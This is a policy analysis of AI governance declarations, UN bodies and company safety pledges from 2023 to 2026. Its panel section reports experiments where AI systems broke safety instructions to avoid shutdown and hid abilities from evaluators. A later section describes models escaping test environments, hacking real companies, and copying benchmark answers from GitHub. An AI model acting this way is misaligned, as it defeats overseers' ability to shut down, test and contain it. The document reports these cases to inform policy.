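Both governments endorsed the declaration from India's summit a year later. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that people expected it on the Friday, but it came out late on Saturday 21 February, with 88 endorsements. Three more countries joined in the following days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That total includes two organisations, the EU and a UN fund for agricultural development, so 89 countries had joined by 24 February.

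The declaration, as published by the AI Impact Summit (2026), has seven themes:

- access to AI resources
- economic growth
- secure and trusted AI
- science
- social empowerment
- skills
- energy efficiency

Under most of them, the governments "take note of" work such as a charter on spreading AI more widely or a handbook on training workers. In diplomatic language, this means acknowledging that a document exists without approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages.

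The words "safety", "oversight" and "governance" do not occur in the declaration. Nolan wrote in Fortune that it aims for "ethical safeguards and transparency", but it mentions neither ethics nor transparency. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told her that people at the summit had discussed many risks, including loss of control, more urgently than ever, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

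Britain's endorsement is hard to reconcile with its refusal to sign in Paris. It had wanted more clarity on global governance and more about national security, but a year later a government of the same party endorsed a declaration with less of both. Either Britain had lowered its standard or it had reasons for refusing in Paris that it did not state.

The American position is easier to understand. The New Delhi text omits the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which are in the title of the Paris statement, and includes respect for national sovereignty. At the summit, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology, and nothing in the declaration obstructed that policy.

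The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that reached EU delegations on 10 February, already contained the final passage on security word for word, so last-minute bargaining did not change it. If somebody removed a reference to risk, they did so more than a week before the summit. The drafters may instead have left it out from the start so that everyone could sign.

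### What became of the Bletchley warning

The change is clearest in the passages where each group of governments came closest to describing a danger.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Serious, even catastrophic" harm from frontier models | Risks to the integrity of information | None named, only "potential security aspects" |
| Causes | Misuse, and systems that depart from human intent | Not discussed | Not discussed |
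| Response | Testing by developers, shared research | Further work on these risks and on transparency | "Industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation |
| Human oversight | One item in a list | Not in the passage on safety | Absent |

The Paris signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not restate the warning behind that work. Their own promise concerned information integrity, which mainly means disinformation and faked material. That is a real problem, but quite different from a model escaping its developer's control.

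In New Delhi the governments agreed that a better understanding of "the potential security aspects" remained important, but they did not specify what might go wrong or who might be harmed. The statement's next clause is about security "in AI systems", so a reader could take the whole passage to be about protecting AI from hackers. At Bletchley governments had been at least as worried about the harm AI could do to people.

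The New Delhi declaration does not mention keeping AI under human control. Of the 28 countries that signed the earlier warning at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed it. So did 16 of the 20 countries, including Finland and Norway, that called for human control of AI seven months later, in September 2026.

A government can, without hypocrisy, sign a weak text to stay on good terms with the host and press for a stronger one elsewhere. Its endorsement of a broad declaration is therefore very weak evidence of what it wants. The same caution applies when a minister cites the number of signatories as evidence of a global consensus.

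### The two resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly's resolutions are no less substantive than the summit statements, even though the Assembly includes every UN member. The number of countries involved therefore can't alone explain why the summit statements lack substance.

The United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which members adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. The resolution covers only non-military AI. It mainly calls on states to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and use it to advance the UN's development goals. It also calls on them not to use AI systems that cannot be used in compliance with human rights law. It also encourages human oversight, such as having people review automated decisions.

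China led the next resolution, which members adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. It had more than 140 co-sponsors and American support. It mainly calls on richer countries and international organisations to help developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, which was probably aimed at American restrictions on exports of advanced chips, though the resolution does not mention them. The United States could accept the phrase because it did not oblige the country to lift the restrictions.

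In September 2024 UN members also adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) quotes the compact's aim "to ensure human oversight of technology".

| Text | Date | Supporters | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Mentioned once |
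| US-led resolution | March 2024 | UN membership, no vote | Encouraged, with an example |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | UN membership, no vote | A stated aim |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries | Not in the passage on safety |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | 89 countries by 24 February | Absent |

Oversight disappeared from the texts over time, rather than as the number of supporters grew. An obvious cause is the change of government in Washington in January 2025. The United States led the March 2024 resolution under President Biden, but under Trump it rejected a Paris text that was milder on safety than the Bletchley declaration. Yet the Paris statement was thin even though the United States did not sign it, so the hosts' priorities also mattered. France wanted to attract investment, and India wanted AI to serve development.

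Universal agreement on oversight was possible, but only in a form that did not address the fear behind the later calls for control. The oversight in the March 2024 resolution is mainly the kind that helps a person whom a computer has wrongly refused a loan or a benefit. Neither that resolution nor the Compact repeats the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm. Governments with little AI industry of their own may find that danger remote, while they notice their lack of computers and engineers every day.

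### The scientific panel

Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 put one of the Compact's promises into effect. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

The panel has 40 members. The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality, and only China, Germany and the United States have two. Leila Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says their term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029 and that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for their countries or employers.

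The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Because Bengio has a leading role in both reports, they are not fully independent, and agreement between them is somewhat weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

The United States no longer supported the panel by the time the Assembly appointed it. The Assembly approved the 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote, so support was not close to unanimous.

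Kratsios had told the Security Council in September 2025, a month after the resolution, that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The panel has no power to control AI, and UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory". The American objection makes more sense as a prediction, because a body that defines the problem for 193 governments could prepare the way for one that regulates it, and Guterres has been open about wanting more international governance.

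The panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. The panel must publish an annual report that is "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive", so it can describe the evidence and scientists' disagreements but should not advise governments which policy to adopt. It has no power to enter a laboratory, demand a company's test results or set a capability threshold.

The panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began. By late September it had issued its first thematic brief, according to El Balad. Other briefs are due on the environment, children's safety and how well governance instruments work. The last may be the most useful for judging whether declarations achieve anything. In the preliminary report, the panel complains that the real-world effects of the dozens of existing governance instruments are rarely measured.

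The panel was far blunter about control than the governments in New Delhi. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking", and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It cited laboratory experiments in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, which may let them hide dangerous abilities from evaluators. These experiments show what models can do under artificial conditions, but do not establish how often they would do it in ordinary use. They still weaken any assurance based only on test results.

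The panel also explained that outside evaluation matters because companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the results that developers choose to share. Some developers hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they define the threshold themselves and nobody outside the company verifies it. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors examine.

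That comparison is close to a recommendation. The co-chairs nevertheless declined to make any, arguing that advice would politicise the evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Their caution is sensible for a body that needs the trust of both the United States and China, and that has already lost the US vote. But it has a drawback, which the panel itself called the evidence dilemma. By the time governments have clear evidence, it may be too late to act on it, so someone other than the panel has to recommend action while the evidence is incomplete.

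Two days after the presentation, researchers Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence. Serving in a personal capacity is a weak safeguard if a member's employer sells AI. But people who have never worked with frontier models would have trouble assessing them, and the panel's findings on company secrecy do not read like industry lobbying.

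### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation" and share best practices. Its stated purpose is to close digital divides and help AI contribute to development. Governments do not negotiate rules there.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to every UN member, and 163 countries sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who chaired it with Egriselda López of El Salvador, wanted it to be AI's "San Francisco moment", as quoted by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, a reference to the city where states signed the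 UN Charter in 1945. He also called for "meaningful human oversight".

The result was a summary by the two chairs, which no government had to approve. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging: that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity; that gaps in computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes investment; that human rights need protection, above all those of children; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Human oversight was on the agenda, in a session shared with human rights, but is not one of the four areas.

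The consultations before the meeting help to explain this. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. For many of these governments, capacity-building bears directly on oversight, because a principle about overseeing a model is of little use to a country that cannot test one. The panel cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance.

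The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Sending a low-level representative is a milder protest than voting against, and it meant an American was still present. The EU's representative called for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call the meeting a rare opportunity at a time when options for cooperation are shrinking fast. Tanner and colleagues report that officials and experts who discussed it at a private meeting that month were "broadly constructive". Several saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

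Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, were gathering supporters outside the UN. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The Dialogue is much larger than either group but has no money or technology to offer, while each group has a powerful sponsor that can offer both.

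### Whether consensus texts are empty

The criticism that such statements are empty fits the New Delhi declaration well. A government could comply with it without changing a law, spending money or answering an inspector's questions. The declaration scores close to zero on obligation, precision and delegation.

Resolution 79/325 had at least as much support as the New Delhi statement but a very different result, because its most important instructions were for a UN body rather than for states. The General Assembly cannot make law for its members, but it can create a UN body and give it quite precise instructions, including how large it should be and that it must report every year. The governments at the New Delhi summit had no organisation of their own to instruct, so they took note of what others had made.

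The resolution's effect is also unusually easy to trace, because each step refers to the one before. A UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel, governments promised one in the Compact in 2024, the Assembly created it eleven months later, and its 40 members started work the following February. Although the Compact was non-binding, it led to a new institution within a year and a half.

The Assembly's rules then protected the panel. The United States could have blocked the appointments at a G7 or G20 summit, where leaders decide by consensus, but in the Assembly it could only vote against them. A majority of governments can therefore appoint scientists over American objections, which is encouraging for supporters of the international institution proposed in September 2026, but that majority cannot get inspectors into an American laboratory.

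The panel's contribution is less certain. Bengio's other report already surveyed much of the same evidence, so governments would have had a scientific assessment without the panel. But the whole UN membership commissioned the panel's report, and its authors come from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis as well as the countries usually represented. That may persuade governments that would dismiss a report from a British summit as a rich country's project. No developer has visibly changed its behaviour because of the panel's report.

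The Dialogue is also less permanent than the panel. Its next session, led by the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Tanner and colleagues note that its current mandate provides for no session after that. Governments are due to review the Global Digital Compact at about the same time and could extend the mandate then. If they let it lapse, the panel's members would have nearly two years of their terms left and no dedicated meeting of governments to report to.

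## Pledges that governments asked AI companies to sign

Since 2023, governments have also asked AI companies for written pledges on outside access, testing, security and emergency shutdown. Each pledge covers the signing company's own conduct, so it could change that conduct without an institution or a law in between.

Governments have accepted promises from AI companies for different reasons. The Biden administration presented them as a stopgap. Its September 2023 fact sheet, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, described working with companies "to take steps now" while the administration moved towards regulation. Trump prefers promises to regulation, and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Britain has little legal power over AI laboratories in California, but it can invite their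 chief executives to a summit.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the summit that Britain and South Korea hosted. They included most of the leading American developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists Mistral, Samsung, two organisations from the Middle East and Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Zhipu signed one day before ministers at the summit issued a statement that the Chinese government did not join.

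Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, measuring and reducing the severe risks of its models. The companies also promised to define the thresholds at which a risk would become "intolerable", as Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains. They would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, a more drastic promise than any government made in the statements of those years.

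But the wording left room for judgement. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) quotes a promise to assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". Companies would publish how they carried out their promises, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

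The commitments therefore had one firm requirement, a document due by a known date. Soon after the deadline, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI-testing non-profit METR, named seven signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Four more companies had joined since Seoul, bringing the total to 20 signatories. Not counting IBM and Samsung, 11 of them had published frameworks, including ten of the original sixteen.

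Nvidia published its framework later, bringing the total to twelve. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed the other six companies as having no framework. Inflection's failure matters less than some of the others, because it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before the Seoul summit and was no longer competing at the frontier. Mistral has no such excuse, and it signed another safety pledge in Paris in November 2026.

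The Seoul deadline probably did not produce the most important of the eleven frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the summit. The deadline's influence is much easier to see in companies such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, which published theirs in the first weeks of February 2025. They had had years to write one, so the shared deadline is the simplest explanation for why they finished at about the same time.

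### What was in the frameworks

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, judged the Seoul promises part by part. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that most of the companies failed on at least one part, including Meta and xAI, which METR had counted as having published a framework. Both counts can be right, because METR checked whether a framework existed, while the Midas Project checked whether it did everything the company had promised.

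*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve frameworks and found that a company could score 54% by adopting the best practice of each of its competitors. That is triple the median score, which was therefore about 18%. Absolute scores depend heavily on what the graders think a perfect framework contains, but a company can't easily call 54% unrealistic, because every practice behind it was already in use somewhere in the industry.

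The audit also found, more seriously, that many commitments were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had complied. The Seoul promise to halt development depends on thresholds that the companies write themselves, and if a threshold is vague enough, no model will ever clearly cross it.

Some frameworks also included disclaimers that would let companies abandon their promises. *Two more disclaimers from both policies that worry me*, a forum post by somebody who tracked the commitments, criticized disclaimers in policies published in the week of the deadline. The writer asked whether the Seoul text had allowed companies to drop their promises if others were doing worse or if keeping them was bad for business. It had not, though a company might reply that stopping alone does not improve safety if a less careful competitor carries on. That reply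 has some force, but it also means the promise would lapse in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

The fullest study of whether companies keep such promises covers an earlier set of eight commitments, which seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments.

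In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For each of the 16 companies, they looked for documents the company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, partly because the commitments were loosely worded, and settled those disagreements with the rest of the team.

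The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had had only five months to comply.

The results for single indicators are more revealing than the averages.

| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence of doing it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
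| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Take part in a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies most reliably kept the promises that helped them commercially or took little effort. A company that sells a model has a strong reason to advertise what it can do. Joining a forum took little effort because membership of a consortium run by the American AI Safety Institute was enough. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

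Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft, and eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% is consistent with its scores for individual companies. Companies did somewhat better, at 34%, on rewarding outsiders who find faults in their systems.

A zero in this study means that the scorers found no public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and they have good reasons to keep security details from thieves. Some promises were also a poor fit for some signatories. For example, it makes little sense to score a company on protecting its frontier model if it mostly doesn't build models. The scoring was generous elsewhere, as most companies got full marks for labelling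 AI-generated audio and images, often because they produced neither.

The study also can't show that the pledge caused the good behaviour. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months between signing and scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better from the start. The selection problem that makes joint calls hard to evaluate also applies here, because a company signs most readily when it already does what the pledge requires.

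### Promises dropped, rewritten or overruled

Companies can change the frameworks they write. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had been the first large developer to publish a framework, and its conditional pause had come closest to the central promise of the Seoul text.

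Anthropic delayed a training run in November, nine months after it had weakened the pledge. Companies can be careful without a strong promise, and they can also break one, so changes in a framework's text are an imperfect guide to what a company will do. Weakening a pledge still matters to outsiders, because without a published rule to hold the company to, they can only hope that it will choose caution again.

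Promises of access have a poor record too. At Bletchley, four large developers agreed to let Britain's institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet done so. Even when a company is willing to give a foreign government access, its own government may object. In September 2026, Washington asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers.

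### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

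The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training as well as after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems

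The first layer includes making sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had done this during tests. The companies promised Trump more on containment than Finland and Norway had asked of them eight days earlier.

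The external auditor assesses only whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what to intend, so a company with a weak control that works as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could both announce a clean audit after very different examinations. The reports go to the company's own board, which is useful if the directors are willing to overrule the chief executive, but the public and the government might not learn what the auditor found.

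The original accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies met members of Trump's AI task force and agreed on deadlines. The White House published these in a statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 the companies are to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", and to announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

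These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. Journalists can ask each company in January for the name of its auditor. The minimum standards will be much harder to judge, since the word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. The companies are also to hire auditors a month before the standards are due, which is an odd order. That may be harmless if the auditors help write the standards, though they would then be less independent when they apply them.

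### The Paris Call and its off switch

Ten companies signed Macron's Paris Call on 9 November 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The six governments were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The civil society groups that signed included LawZero, a research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded, and SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices (ABC Color, *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA que pongan en riesgo*, 2026).

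Google, Meta, the United States and China did not join the Paris Call. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Call and the White House accord. Google, which has some of the most capable models, has promised Trump an auditor. Unlike the Paris signatories, it has not promised to open its models to independent experts and provide a way to interrupt them.

That promise of interruption is the most concrete in the Paris text, and its value depends on how a company distributes its model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone. Mistral and Black Forest Labs also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a developer cannot interrupt a copy on someone else's computer. For these models, the promise would have to mean something else, perhaps that each user can stop their own copy.

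A switch also helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The signatories promised better alerts about serious incidents, which partly addresses this problem. They did not agree on shared risk limits, as Stanciuc notes, so each company still decides how dangerous a model's behaviour must become before it uses the switch.

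The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit, objected that the declaration is weak. The objection is fair, since the declaration has no sanctions or timetable. But the promised public repository of test results could put some pressure on companies even without sanctions, if they fill it. An empty entry would embarrass a company. In the White House study, the lack of such a public record was the main obstacle to finding out which companies had kept their word.

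Macron treats pledges as a first step toward law. The day after the Paris Call, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were due to sign a separate charter on children, which would commit them to outside audits before they offer models to minors. In an interview quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron promised to push for European regulation and called the agreements the start of regulating frontier AI.

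### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles came from King Charles III, who has no power to make policy. He brought technology executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that arranges private discussions on international affairs, then ran the talks that produced the ten principles. Charles launched them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with Burnham among the guests.

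The foundation said the aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system", according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and others helped to draft the text. The BBC reported that the companies had agreed to it, but none has formally signed, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). They also have no duty to report on how they act on it. Royal sources said the companies showed their support by taking part and attending.

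The document is therefore the weakest of the five as a pledge, but parts of it are more thoughtful than the stronger pledges. One principle is that decisions to kill, convict, or deny somebody care or liberty must remain human decisions, and that the human must actually decide rather than sign off as a formality. This rules out having a person approve whatever the machine recommends, which many government texts would permit. Another principle, as quoted by The National, is that "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A claimant's lawyer could quote that sentence against a company, though the defence would have ample room to dispute what counts as "proportionate" and "foreseeable".

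The drafters also want governments to agree internationally on red lines for biological weapons, attacks on critical systems, and AI that copies itself on its own. Neither companies nor a king can make an international agreement of this kind.

### Who checks, and what a breach costs

| Pledge | Companies | Who checks | By when | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | Nobody appointed; academics scored them later | No date | None |
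| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16, later 20 | Nobody appointed; METR and others keep lists | February 2025 | None |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | An auditor that each company hires | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 10 | Independent experts would test models; nobody appointed to check the other promises | No date announced | None |
| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | None formally | Nobody | No date | None |

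Breaking a pledge can still have legal consequences, despite what the last column may suggest. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and could in principle treat broken safety promises the same way. Shareholders of a listed company can also sue over misleading statements. Both routes require proof that the company did not do what it said, which is difficult when the promise is to act "as appropriate", so vague wording protects companies from legal action as well as criticism.

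Wang and colleagues proposed a low-effort improvement, in which each company would publish a report six months after signing on what it did about each promise and what it would not have done without the pledge. Companies would naturally present themselves favorably, but a false statement about a specific action is easier to disprove than a general one about responsibility. The report would also at least address what would have happened without the pledge, which outsiders can rarely work out.

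### Whether pledges delay law

Companies argue that pledges work faster than laws, because a company can start testing for a new danger the week it discovers one, while a legislature may need years. They also argue that voluntary rules let them try different methods before anyone knows which works best, and apply one set of practices in countries whose laws differ. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the White House accord a significant step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind valued the Dumfries principles because they go "beyond regulation" to questions about values.

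Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued instead, at Dumfries House in September, that each company is responsible for safe deployment, and he opposed a coordinated pause. The White House accord contains nearly the same idea. This approach suits a company that trusts its own safeguards, but it doesn't reduce the competitive pressure that led companies to write exceptions into their frameworks. If each developer would slow down only when the others do, leaving each one responsible for itself means that none will slow down.

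Critics worry that pledges give companies a reputation for safety without the expense, and let politicians take credit for acting without passing a law. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British ministry in 2024 whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the ministry cited the Seoul agreements instead of answering, saying they "speak for themselves". More than two years later, Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

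That does not prove that the pledges caused the delay. Elections, lobbying and the wish to attract investment would all have slowed a British bill anyway. In the United States, the law firm Crowell & Moring observed in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the accord came amid growing calls to regulate and was lighter than the voluntary government review of new models that Trump had ordered in June. But Trump already opposed new AI rules, so the accord is unlikely to have displaced a law he would otherwise have signed. It may have made waiting easier for hesitant members of Congress.

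Some executives have asked for more than the pledges they signed. Altman said at the G7 summit in June that safety should not be left to technology companies, according to WGAU (2026). Two months after Amodei signed the accord, he asked for a law requiring risk assessments, The Business Times reports. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

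One pledge did become law, which is the best evidence against the critics. In September 2025 California passed an act that requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, the kind of document companies had promised at Seoul. If a company breaks its own framework, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Legislators had working examples to copy, and companies that already had frameworks could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. The signatories of the White House accord also allowed for legislation, agreeing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

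However, California's approach gives companies a reason to promise less in the next version of their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them. A legislature can prevent this only by deciding itself what a framework must contain, including the risk thresholds that neither the companies in Paris nor the ministers in Seoul agreed on.

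## Open letters to governments from scientists and legislators

Scientists and legislators who want governments to act on AI often write open letters, because scientists can't order a company to isolate a model and a legislator can't pass a law alone. Their demands tend to be bolder than anything a head of government would sign, partly because the writers won't have to carry them out. Since 2023, leaders have quoted some of these letters, and one request, for a world summit on AI, was met within seven months. Calls for pauses and bans have had much less success.

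### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 several hundred researchers published a letter about AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported more than 200 signatories, while dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reported 463 from 34 countries. By 19 October the list had 499 names, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, and Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject.

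The letter, as dpa-AFX quotes it, has three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test such models should adopt strong containment at once and "initially default to air gapping", which means disconnecting the models from outside networks.
- An international body should standardise safer ways to give models wider access, and should record failures of containment.
- Organisations must report security incidents of this kind to the body, and the reports should eventually become public.

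CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* adds a demand for "independent oversight", which is not among the three recommendations. The proposed body would write standards and keep a register. The recommendations would not give it the power to inspect laboratories or forbid tests, so it would be much weaker than the atomic energy agency Støre had in mind.

The scientists addressed containment, which the leaders had not mentioned three weeks earlier when they called for more testing. The cases that InfoCom describes show why it matters that test machines are offline by default. Anthropic went through more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real companies, because a partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. That mistake is much harder to make if somebody has to connect the machines deliberately.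 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment built on software from Britain's AI Security Institute and copied answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, which it could not have reached without a network connection.

Isolating a model costs developers fairly little during a test but a great deal once it is on sale, because customers pay for agents that can use the internet. The first recommendation covers deployment too, and the most capable models on the market can find and exploit software flaws. "Initially" suggests that the scientists wanted a temporary measure, but they gave no date for reconnecting a model, and their only condition was better standards from a body that does not exist. Their advice on models that stay connected is easier to follow. They said developers should consider how poorly anyone can predict a model's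 behaviour when deciding what it may do.

### Did Brussels answer?

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner in charge of technology, told Reuters on Friday 9 October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI agents. The Russian-language report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* presents this as a reaction to the letter, but the letter came out four days after the interview.

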